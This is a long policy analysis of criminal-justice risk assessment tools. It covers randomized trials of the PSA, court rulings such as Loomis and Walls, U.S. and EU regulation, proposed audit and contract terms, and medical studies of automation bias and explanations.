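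### The trial in Utah

A newer trial in four Utah counties tested the same tool on much stricter judges. Imai and colleagues published their analysis in June 2026. Each defendant stayed in the same group, either with the PSA or without it, for every arrest. The counts in their table imply that the sample of 9,855 cases already excludes later arrests of the same people. The trial also left out people whose out-of-state records Utah's software could not read.

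In the table below, "release" means the judge did not require cash bail, although some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons. The shares in the last row are what remains after subtracting the other three.

| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Share of cases without / with the PSA | New arrest within two years without / with the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 13.3% / 18.0% | 9.8% / 11.8% |
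| Release | No release | 5.0% / 5.6% | 17.4% / 15.9% |
| Cash bail | Release | 52.7% / 46.1% | 14.0% / 14.8% |
| Cash bail | No release | 29.0% / 30.3% | 23.1% / 23.9% |

The 52.7% and 46.1% are shares of all cases. In cases where the PSA recommended release, judges imposed cash bail about 80% of the time when they did not see the PSA and 72% when they did. Seeing the PSA therefore made judges more lenient, but they still rejected most of its release recommendations.

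The arrest rates cannot show who decided well, because nobody knows what the people given cash bail would have done if released. Among people whom the PSA recommended releasing, those given cash bail had a higher arrest rate than those released (in cases decided without the PSA, 14.0% against 9.8%). This does not establish that the judges correctly spotted the riskier people. Bail prevented some arrests if, say, 20% of those given it would have been arrested after release, but it made things worse if only 10% would have been, for example by causing people to lose their jobs.

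Comparing the two groups within a row is also misleading. Among people whom the judge released and the PSA recommended releasing, the arrest rate was 9.8% when the judge did not see the PSA and 11.8% when the judge did. But showing judges the PSA changed who was in that row, because judges released people they would otherwise have given cash bail.

Comparing the whole groups avoids this problem. Combining the rows gives a new-arrest rate of about 16.3% without the PSA and 17.1% with it, a difference that chance could explain.

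The method used in Dane County can also be applied to Utah's published shares. In every 100 cases, judges with the PSA released about 5.3 more people, of whom 4.5 had no new arrest and 0.8 did. If both kinds of mistake count equally, mistakes fell by about 3.6 per 100 cases, plus or minus roughly 1.7. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and Imai and colleagues do not report it.

Most of this improvement may come from leniency alone. About 16% of the additional people released had a new arrest, close to the rate for everyone in the trial. Judges might have done about as well by releasing five more people in every 100 at random, although the margin of error on that 16% is wide. The result also depends on values, because someone who considers a release followed by an arrest more than about five times as bad as a needless cash bail would prefer the decisions made without the PSA.

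Imai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. As the harm assigned to cash bail rises, decisions made with the PSA are more often better than those made without it. The PSA's funder, Arnold Ventures, partly funded this work.

### What a risk score cannot tell the judge

The PSA estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone. It does not estimate what cash bail would change. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups to show why this matters:

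- *Safe* defendants would have no new arrest under either decision.
- *Preventable* cases would have an arrest only if released.
- *Backlash* cases would have an arrest only if given cash bail.
- *Hopeless* cases would have an arrest under either decision.

A perfect risk score would put the "preventable" and "hopeless" groups together at the top and the "safe" and "backlash" groups together at the bottom, although cash bail helps only with the "preventable" group. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would also account for what happens under the alternative decision. They have not built one for any court. Nobody can see both outcomes for the same person, so a court would have to rely on estimates and on stated assumptions about how to weigh the harms.

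The model page proposed earlier includes a warning that its figures do not show whether detention would prevent an arrest. Given the Dane County estimate of 5%, that warning could matter more to the decision than a narrower interval around the score.

### Do judges override for good reasons?

If judges often depart from the tool's recommendations, its value depends on whether those departures are sound. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond. They found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation made judges better at knowing when to reject it.

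Some departures rest on facts missing from the data. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They looked for simple rules that matched most of each magistrate's decisions. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions did not fit any good rule. The researchers read the records for a sample of these decisions, and every case involved a data or form error, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the database did not contain.

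That is evidence that unusual decisions often have a reason, but it does not show that the reasons were good. The magistrates were departing from their own habits rather than from a risk score, and the study did not test whether those decisions led to better outcomes.

Much of what looks like individual judgment may also depend on which judge hears the case. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for two different magistrates. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A tool might reduce these differences if judges followed it, but the Dane County and Utah judges often did not.

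Researchers can study overrides without running an experiment when a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 people and police arrest 10 of them, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar people and police arrest 14. The lenient judge's ten additional releases account for four additional arrests, so people whom only the lenient judge would release have an estimated arrest risk of 40%. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang use such differences between judges to compare decisions with an algorithm's recommendations when judges override it.

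The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, plus ten more people. The Harris County results are a reason to check this assumption. If one judge is stricter with young people and the other with older people, the groups they release differ by more than those ten people, and the 40% no longer describes a specific group.

### Evidence from courts without trials

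Most courts introduce a tool without randomising who sees it, so researchers look for comparisons that resemble a trial. One method compares people whose scores fall just above and just below a cut-off. They have almost the same risk, but the judge receives different advice about them. Another method compares places that adopt a tool at different times. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail in Kentucky and Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing as examples of such work.

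These methods can cover whole states and many years, but other changes may affect the results. If a county adopts a tool in the same month that its jail runs out of space, releases may rise for either reason. The cut-off method avoids most of this problem but measures the tool's effect only on people near the cut-off.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions in New York City with those a machine-learning model would have made. According to Manchanda and colleagues' summary of the study, such models could predict missed hearings better than judges while reducing both detention and racial disparities. But the simulation assumed that the court would follow the model every time, and judges in the two trials did not always follow the PSA.

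Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk assessment tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. Their conclusion fits both trials, but they searched for studies selectively. Most of the research also comes from the United States, and courts elsewhere could respond differently.

### What this means for Requirements 4 to 6

The PSA already meets much of Requirement 4. Its point system is public, and *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) seeks to improve its rules while keeping them highly transparent and interpretable. The weak effects therefore show that an interpretable calculation is not enough to bring judges' decisions close to a tool's recommendations or to substantially reduce their mistakes.

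The two PSA trials do not show that interpretability is useless, because neither compared the PSA with an opaque tool. Judges might have made worse use of a score that nobody could explain. The PSA also falls short on presentation, because its six-point score leaves the judge to guess the probability.

The trials provide even less evidence about confidence estimates and training. They randomised only whether the judge received the PSA, so they could not separate the effect of including an interval in the report, or of training the judge, from the overall result. The experiments with court staff described earlier varied the wording and the range, but they used written cases in which nobody's freedom was at stake.

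Arrest rates would also not reveal whether the requirements help defendants contest their scores.

### A trial that would test the requirements

A state could test all three requirements in courts that already use a tool. Every judge would still receive the score, and the state would vary what comes with it.

| Requirement | What varies | How the court assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| 4: interpretable predictions | The current report, or one with the probability in words and numbers, the points for each fact and the source of each entry | At random, case by case |
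| 5: confidence estimates | The report with or without an interval and the number of similar past cases | At random, case by case, separately from the first choice |
| 6: training | The course described earlier | Judges take it in random order, with several months between groups |

Combining the two report features produces four versions of the report, and every case helps to test both features. If 6,200 cases enter the trial, about 3,100 will have an interval and 3,100 will not, across both layouts. That is enough for a good chance of detecting a fall in cash bail from 25% to 22%. Testing whether the features work better together than separately would take far more cases.

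The effect of training has to be studied differently because judges cannot unlearn a course between cases. If the court trained 20 of its 40 judges and compared the two groups, differences between the judges could hide the effect. If each judge decided 150 cases and had moderately consistent habits, the 6,000 cases might provide only as much information as 700 independent ones. If judges take the course at different times, the court can compare each judge's decisions before and after it, and use the decisions of judges still waiting for the course to account for other changes.

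Judges may apply what they learn from the new report to cases where they see the old one. A judge who has read that 11 of 100 people with a violence flag are arrested may remember it when the old report shows only the flag. The court could reduce this problem by giving each judge only one layout, though it would then need more judges. The interval carries over less because it varies with the defendant's record. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases can alter a tool's estimated effect. A court could run similar simulations with its own past cases before choosing a design.

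Each of the four meanings of "works" needs its own measure:

- *Understanding.* In a random sample of cases, the judge states how many of 100 similar people will be arrested, before the report is out of sight.
- *Prediction.* In another sample, the judge estimates the defendant's own risk before and after seeing the score. Researchers later compare both estimates with the outcomes of those released.
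- *Decisions.* The court records the conditions of release, any departure from the recommendation and the reason for it.
- *Contestation.* A second assessor rescores a random sample of cases soon after the hearing, and the court counts how many of the errors the parties had already caught. It corrects any others at once.

Asking judges for an estimate before they see the score may itself improve their judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes experiments on legal decisions in which people were more accurate when they judged the evidence before seeing incorrect AI advice than when they judged it afterwards. When the advice was correct, seeing it first did not reliably improve accuracy. The court should therefore ask for early estimates in only some cases, chosen at random, to separate the effect of asking from the effect of the report.

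New arrests should not be the main outcome. If a better report changed the bail decision for 5 people in 100, and bail affected the behaviour of 5% of those people, as in the Dane County estimate, the arrest rate would change by 0.25 percentage points. Each group would need about 470,000 cases for a good chance of detecting that change. The court should still monitor arrests and missed hearings in case of unexpected harm.

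The defence should receive the same report as the judge so that the study can test whether lawyers catch errors. Sharing the report makes it harder to assume that it affects defendants only through the judge's decision. The measures of understanding, decisions and corrections do not depend on that assumption, which is another reason to put them first.

The trial should also run well beyond the first three months, because the change in Kentucky faded with time. The court should state in advance what would count as success, such as catching twice as many errors before the decision. It should decide, too, what it will do if judges understand the new report better but make the same decisions. It might still keep the report to help defendants who need to challenge a score.

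## Writing the requirements into law, contracts and court rules

Even a successful trial of the better report would not oblige a court to keep using it. That would require giving someone a duty to provide the report, with a consequence for neglecting it. The best-known American attempt to create such a duty is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which requires that judges receive a written warning.

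### The claim and the ruling in Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report contained COMPAS bar charts that put him at high risk on all three scales. It also included a note to the judge that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited the scores. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years of confinement followed by five years of supervision.

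Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its accuracy when the calculation was secret, because it was based on the behaviour of a group, and because it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. He had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have disputed any of them. The score was only one of several factors. Men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both.

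The answer on secrecy only partly solves the problem. A defendant can point out a wrong entry but cannot prove that it changed a secret score, as Glenn Rodríguez found with his parole board. Loomis's report also listed only 21 questions, while the full COMPAS form has 137.

The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score may help a judge decide whether a person can live safely under supervision, but it may not be the determining factor, and the judge must explain what else supports the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry five written cautions:

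- The company treats the calculation as a trade secret, so nobody outside it knows how the tool weighs each factor.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation for Wisconsin. Tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
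- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to enforce. At sentencing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. At a later hearing, the judge said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. A defendant can hardly disprove a judge's statement about what he would have done. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and that distinction is difficult to enforce for the same reason.

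### Do written warnings change anything?

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicts that the warnings will not make judges usefully sceptical. The warnings mention that studies have "raised questions" about race but do not name the studies or give the size of the effect, so a judge cannot tell how much to discount a score. Most judges also lack the information to evaluate a tool whose workings are secret, while official endorsements encourage them to use it. People also tend to shift their judgments towards a number they have seen, even when they know it is weak evidence, an effect called anchoring.

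Justice Abrahamson's concurring opinion supports the point about understanding. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. They had also refused a brief from Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS. Abrahamson wanted trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. That would produce better reasons than a standard warning does, but only if trial judges learn more about the tool than the justices were able to.

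The prediction about anchoring is less certain. The Harvard comment relies on general research about how people treat numbers and expert advice, not on a test of these warnings. Judges in Dane County and Utah often departed from the PSA's recommendations even though they had not received such warnings. The comment acknowledges that judges might discount the scores too much. It recommends stricter measures, such as excluding tools whose method is secret, which would make the first warning unnecessary.

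### Getting access to the scoring

A Kansas case went further than *Loomis* on access. John Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the sentencing guidelines called for probation. Under state law, a judge could place him under the stricter supervision of community corrections only if the LSI-R questionnaire rated him at moderate risk or above. It rated him high risk. His lawyer asked for the completed form but got only a cover page with totals for general subjects. The law entitled the defence to see a "diagnostic report", but the trial judge refused to release the rest of the form because such a report, in the judge's view, had to come from a medical provider.

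In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence and ordered the trial court to give the defence every question, answer and item score from his risk assessment. The court held that the assessment was part of the presentence report, which the defence had a statutory right to see. It also found a due process violation, because the law required the judge to rely on a score that Walls had no chance to challenge.

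The two cases differ partly in how the courts used the scores. Loomis's score was officially one consideration among many, while the court could not have sent Walls to community corrections without his. The Kansas reasoning would therefore fit any rule that attaches an automatic consequence to a score, such as Louisiana's bar on parole hearings, although the unpublished Kansas decision does not bind Louisiana courts. The Kansas order excluded proprietary material, which Walls had not requested. A lawyer can use the item scores to see which answers raised the total, but cannot necessarily check how the publisher chose the items or the cut-offs.

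Secrecy is also at issue in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The plaintiffs, who received life sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles, allege that New York's parole authorities use COMPAS without knowing how it treats youth. One plaintiff, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13 and scored high for violent felony risk at 26. If COMPAS counts his early conviction against him while the law treats his age at the time as a reason for leniency, the parole board would need to know the tool's weights to correct for this.

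Even with access, a defendant who finds a scoring error may still get no remedy. In the Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *State v. Thor L. Jepsen* (2020), everyone agreed that an assessor had scored the defendant's Static-99R one point too high, which made him "low-moderate" instead of "low" risk. Both sides had recommended probation, but the judge imposed three years in prison and five of supervision. To be resentenced, Jepsen had to show that the judge relied on the error. Even then, the state could defeat his claim by proving that the sentence would have been the same. The appeals court upheld the sentence because the trial judge had stressed the seriousness of the offence and Jepsen's lack of remorse, and had mentioned the score only once.

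They may well have been right about that sentence, but the test makes it very hard to get a remedy for a wrong score after sentencing. A duty to correct errors is therefore most useful before the hearing.

### Rules in California, Idaho and the federal government

Courts make these decisions only when a defendant appeals. Legislatures can impose duties in advance, but few have. *Judging Risk* points out that American criminal justice lacks regulations on how to assess these tools, how experts should review them and what standard judges should apply.

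| Rule | Main duty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 36 (2019) | Pretrial agencies must validate their tools at least every three years, including for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and publish the results | A pass mark, and tools used at sentencing or parole |
| Idaho's law on pretrial tools (2019) | The data and records used to build and validate a tool must be open to the public. A defendant may see every calculation behind the score, and nobody may use trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. | A fixed schedule for new validations, and tools used after trial |
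| Federal memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal | Courts, state governments and numerical standards |

California's rule bears on Requirement 5 and Idaho's on Requirement 4. An Idaho lawyer can check how a score was calculated but may not learn whether the tool fits the county. California's validation tests that fit but doesn't check the entries for any one defendant. Moore and colleagues want other states to copy California's periodic audits and extend them to sentencing, parole and prison classification. However, three years is a long interval, since a software fault introduced just after one audit could affect every defendant until the next.

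The federal memorandum, from the White House budget office, applies to executive agencies. They had until April 2026 to implement its minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver.

The memorandum could cover the risk assessments that federal prison staff must periodically carry out under the First Step Act. It does not cover the PTRA, because the federal courts are a separate branch of government. It also does not give a defendant a right to sue.

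### Court and probation tools under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is broader. It places duties on both the organisation that develops an AI system (the provider) and the one that uses it (the deployer).

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI that relies solely on profiling (the automated evaluation of personal data) or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit an offence. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) note in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* that a tool like OxRec would be illegal if no human intervened in the assessment. If a probation officer signs whatever the software has filled in, that condition is met only formally.

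If a person does make the assessment, the Act's high-risk list includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to estimate the risk of offending or reoffending. A separate entry covers AI that helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Most of the duties that correspond to the Partnership on AI's three requirements apply to high-risk systems.

| Partnership requirement | Articles | Duty | Not specified |
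|---|---|---|---|
| 4: interpretable predictions | 13 | The provider must make the output interpretable for the deployer and supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits | Publication of the weights |
| 5: confidence estimates | 13 and 15 | The system must be appropriately accurate, and the instructions must state how accurate it is and by what measure | A minimum accuracy, or an interval for each person |
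| 6: user training | 4, 14 and 26 | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The design must help those people stay alert to automation bias and let them disregard the output. Article 4 adds a general duty of AI literacy. | An exam or a pass mark |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act mainly serves the deployer. A probation service could receive full instructions while the defendant gets only a risk label, so a court that wants defence lawyers to be able to recompute scores has to require this itself. The most useful provision for enforcement may be in Article 26, which obliges deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to think it presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

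The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and set new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to court and probation tools, and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

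The European Commission's original Omnibus proposal would also have replaced organisations' duty under Article 4 with a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy. A court would do better to base its training rule on Article 26, which is more specific about who needs to be competent and for what.

### Does a simple formula count as AI?

These duties apply only if the tool is an "AI system", which Article 3 defines as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The definition covers such systems whether or not they keep learning after launch.

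The Dutch Inspectorate decided that the Act covers OxRec but not three older tools, including the STATIC-99R. OxRec's weights come from a regression on past cases, whereas the Inspectorate considered the older tools' rules to be devised by people. Bijlsma and colleagues find this distinction unconvincing because the older tools are also based on statistical research. The Act does exempt systems that follow rules defined only by people, but this exemption seems to be meant for software that sorts or filters records, for example to find last month's customers.

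They also examine two arguments for leaving OxRec out. The Commission's guidelines exempt very simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but this exemption does not fit OxRec, which combines several facts about a person and produces results that no such rule of thumb would reproduce. The better argument is that people chose the facts and the structure of OxRec's formula and the computer only estimated the weights, whereas training a neural network also determines which combinations of facts matter. But some spam filters also only estimate weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists routinely call them machine learning.

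A broad definition of AI could extend the Act to ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one could exempt tools that affect a person's liberty, even though the Act lists their field as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues think both readings are defensible and expect the EU's Court of Justice to decide. The Commission's guidelines are closer to the broad reading, but they are not binding.

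Whether a tool meets the definition can also depend on trivial details. Staff can fill in some of these assessments on paper, in which case there is no "machine-based system", even though a false entry does the same harm as it would on a screen. A court can avoid the problem by applying its own rules to every risk assessment tool, whether or not anyone calls it AI.

### Sample contract terms

Moore and colleagues argue that governments should demand transparency when they buy a tool. They mean a clear account of how the tool produces its output, not necessarily publication of its source code. A contract can also add the numbers that the statutes leave out. But it binds only those who sign it, so a court needs its own rule to bind judges and staff and to give defendants rights. The terms below are for the hypothetical county and would be divided between the contract and the court rule.

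| Duty | Measure | Threshold | Responsible person | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputable scores | An outside analyst recalculates 200 random scores each quarter, and one test case for every branch of the formula after each software update | Every score matches | The vendor's technical lead | The vendor fixes the fault within ten days and lists everyone affected. If any risk category was wrong, the court suspends the tool at once. |
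| Yearly calibration | The observed-to-expected ratio for all released defendants and for each subgroup | 0.80 to 1.25 | The county's pretrial director | If the overall ratio fails, the court suspends the tool. If a subgroup fails, the vendor has 60 days to correct the tool, and a second failure on new data leads to suspension. |
| Stated uncertainty | The court checks 50 reports a month | Every report gives the rate as a count of people, its 95% interval and the number of similar past cases | The vendor's product manager | The judge disregards the score until the vendor supplies a complete report |
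| Certified users | Staff score 20 old files each year, and judges and lawyers take the tests for their roles | Staff get the final scores right in at least 18 files; the others reach a pass mark set in advance | The court's training officer | Staff lose access to the software, and judges receive no scores, until they pass. Lawyers must retake the test. |
| Suspension | The court records when it learned of a failure and when it told judges and lawyers | Notice within one working day | The presiding judge | The state court administration takes over the decision on whether to use the tool |

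If all 200 recalculated scores match, the true share of wrong scores is probably below 1.5%. A random sample could still miss a fault that affects only a few people, so each branch of the formula needs its own test case. Such a test would have caught the swapped formulas in OxRec, which the Dutch services later suspended.

The calibration threshold works well for the county as a whole. With 1,000 people and 165 expected arrests, an accurate tool would fall outside the range by chance in fewer than one year in 100. A tool as inaccurate as the one in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 0.73, would fall outside it in about nine years in ten.

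The same threshold would be useless for a group of 60 women. Even if the tool correctly gave each of them a 15% chance of arrest, the ratio would fall outside the range almost half the time. The county should therefore wait until it has pooled about 540 people per subgroup, as suggested earlier. Even then, an accurate tool would fail about 3% of the time in each subgroup. With six subgroups, at least one would fail by chance in about one year in six, so one subgroup failure leads to a correction and only a repeated failure leads to suspension.

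The wording of the threshold can decide whether uncertainty favors the vendor or the county. If the county could suspend the tool only when the whole 95% interval lay outside the range, the tool with a ratio of 0.73 would stay in use, because its interval reaches 0.84. If the vendor had to show that the whole interval lay inside the range, an accurate tool would fail about one year in five. The sample term uses the ratio itself, which at this sample size rarely passes an inaccurate tool or fails an accurate one.

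Suspending the tool can also do harm, because judges make mistakes without it. The court needs a written procedure for cases without a score, and an outside analyst should repeat the failed check before the court uses the tool again. The court's rule should grant a new hearing to anyone in custody whose risk category was wrong, without requiring proof that the judge relied on it. Jepsen would have had a new hearing under such a rule, though the sentence might have been the same.

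### Who should set the thresholds?

Vendors know the most about their tools, but they profit if the threshold is set at a level those tools already meet. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, providers declare the accuracy of their own systems, and they have considerable freedom to decide what is good enough unless a standard or a regulator defines what is "appropriate". Courts are more independent of the product, but a court that relies on a tool every day also has a reason to avoid suspending it.

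A state board could set the minimum standard. Its members would come from the prosecution, the defence, the courts and the public, and statisticians would advise them. The statisticians can work out how often a threshold would fail an accurate tool, but they have no special authority to decide how many people a county may wrongly label "high risk" to identify one more who will be arrested. The board should choose the numbers before anyone sees the results, and publish its reasons. Counties could then adopt stricter thresholds but not looser ones, so that a defendant's basic protection does not depend on where police arrested him.

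A legislature would have more democratic authority than a board to set the thresholds, but it would be slow to correct one that turned out to be wrong. It could write the duty, the right to disclosure and the consequence of failure into law, and leave the thresholds to the board.

### How a duty becomes a formality

The *Loomis* warnings may lose their effect if judges stop reading them, as the Partnership on AI feared, or if their content goes out of date. The Wisconsin Supreme Court foresaw the second problem and said the text should change as new evidence appears, for example if someone completed a validation study for Wisconsin. But it set no date for a review and named nobody to carry one out.

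Training rules can also become less effective over time. Kansas's court rule, *Kan. R. Rel. Dist. Ct. 110B*, requires the judicial administrator to keep training records. An officer who has not completed an LSI-R assessment within the last six months must take refresher training before doing another. However, an officer who does assessments every week would never have to take it, even if they made the same mistake each time, and the administrator may waive the requirement for hardship or other good cause. A yearly scoring test would catch that officer, and publishing the number of waivers would show whether they had become routine.

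Judges who must give reasons can end up repeating a standard paragraph. After *Loomis*, a judge has to name factors other than COMPAS that support the sentence, but a line such as "the court has considered the gravity of the offence and the defendant's history" would fit almost any case. A court administration could compare a sample of decisions each year. If most contain the same wording whatever the score, the duty to give reasons is no longer making judges think about the tool.

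Audits can fail when the people who conduct them expect nothing to follow from their findings. A county can commission a validation every three years, publish it and keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.73. The administration should therefore publish what followed each check: how many scores staff corrected before a hearing, how many tools it recalibrated or suspended, and how many users lost their certificates. A year without corrections could mean that the tool and its users made no mistakes, or that the auditors missed them. The administration can test this by planting a few known errors in the test files and seeing whether the auditors report them.

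## Applying the requirements in medicine

Doctors face much the same task as judges when software predicts that a patient will fall seriously ill. They have to understand the prediction, know how far to trust it and decide whether to act on it. Four differences affect how well the Partnership on AI's requirements fit:

- Outcomes often arrive sooner. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while a court may wait two years to count new arrests.
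- The doctor and the patient want the same result. A patient can also refuse treatment, but a defendant cannot refuse detention.
- Treatment changes the outcome that the tool predicted. If a tool correctly warns of sepsis and early antibiotics prevent it, the warning will look like a false alarm. Supervision can distort court figures in the same way.
- A regulator reviews some medical software before anyone can sell it. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). No American agency does the same for court tools.

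### The FDA's test of independent review

In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of that exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software meeting all the criteria for the exclusion is exempt from device regulation, and that the FDA regulates the rest.

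Criterion 4 is closest to the Partnership's demand for interpretable predictions. The maker must intend the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating a patient. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds that the FDA will now also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. A doctor who must act within a minute has little time to review the basis for a recommendation, even if it is well described.

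The PSA's public points and definitions would give a judge much of the information the FDA asks for, although using it in a hurried first hearing might make it less likely to meet the FDA's criteria. OxRec would have met those criteria poorly, because Dutch probation officers could not see its weights on their screens.

The FDA's test, Criterion 4, is weaker than it sounds because it concerns what the maker intends, and its wording does not require evidence that doctors can recognise a bad recommendation. A product that fails the test can still reach hospitals as a regulated device, whereas the Partnership would not let courts use a tool that nobody can interpret. Criterion 4 also gives patients no way to see the basis of a recommendation.

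The current version of the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software dates from 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that the statute did not support. The FDA revised it without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* finds that the new text more clearly allows exempt software to give a single recommendation. More products can therefore reach doctors without FDA review, and patients depend more on those doctors to notice mistakes.

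### Do explanations expose a biased model?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice an AI model's errors. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. Each participant read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI help, they were right 73.0% of the time.

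They then saw predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a systematically biased one in three others. About half also saw explanations showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had focused on.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

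The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the result is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one large enough to cancel the harm.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations showed the biased model focusing on areas of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, and that her team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. The result agrees with the earlier experiments in which explanations failed to make people reject wrong advice, and suggests that a court cannot assume a lawyer will recognise a strange attribution chart as a warning.

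Written explanations have since done better in one respect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and a scan. Some worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of advice from the language model GPT-4.

| Advice | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | Accuracy of the model alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis that came with a wrong explanation |
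|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 75% | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 65% for the first choice | 80% for the first choice |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives this little support, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the gain may come from better advice, since the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still showed a benefit in a regression that controlled for this. But it made no significant difference among cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The researchers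 point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice mattered most.

Radiologists were most likely to follow the first choice in the list of five diagnoses when that choice was wrong, even though offering several diagnoses suggests uncertainty. A confidence estimate could mislead its users in the same way.

A radiologist can check a tool's reasoning against the scan, but a judge can check a forecast of arrest only against the facts that went into it. A written explanation in court would therefore be most useful if it linked each step to an entry in the record that a lawyer could look up.

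### When the software declines to answer

When a tool withholds a doubtful prediction, people should in theory decide as they would without the tool. The court rule proposed earlier for the answer "either" depends on this assumption. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians who treated patients in similar written cases.

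On predictions the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the model's prediction. A second group instead saw a message that the model "defers to you". This partly restored accuracy, but clinicians in this group were significantly more likely than those working without AI to leave patients untreated who needed treatment. The effect was strongest among people who had never used AI in their practice.

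Everyone in the second group had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative and that they should make their own assessment. Some may still have treated a withheld prediction as negative, particularly since the model kept giving predictions for the patient's other possible illnesses.

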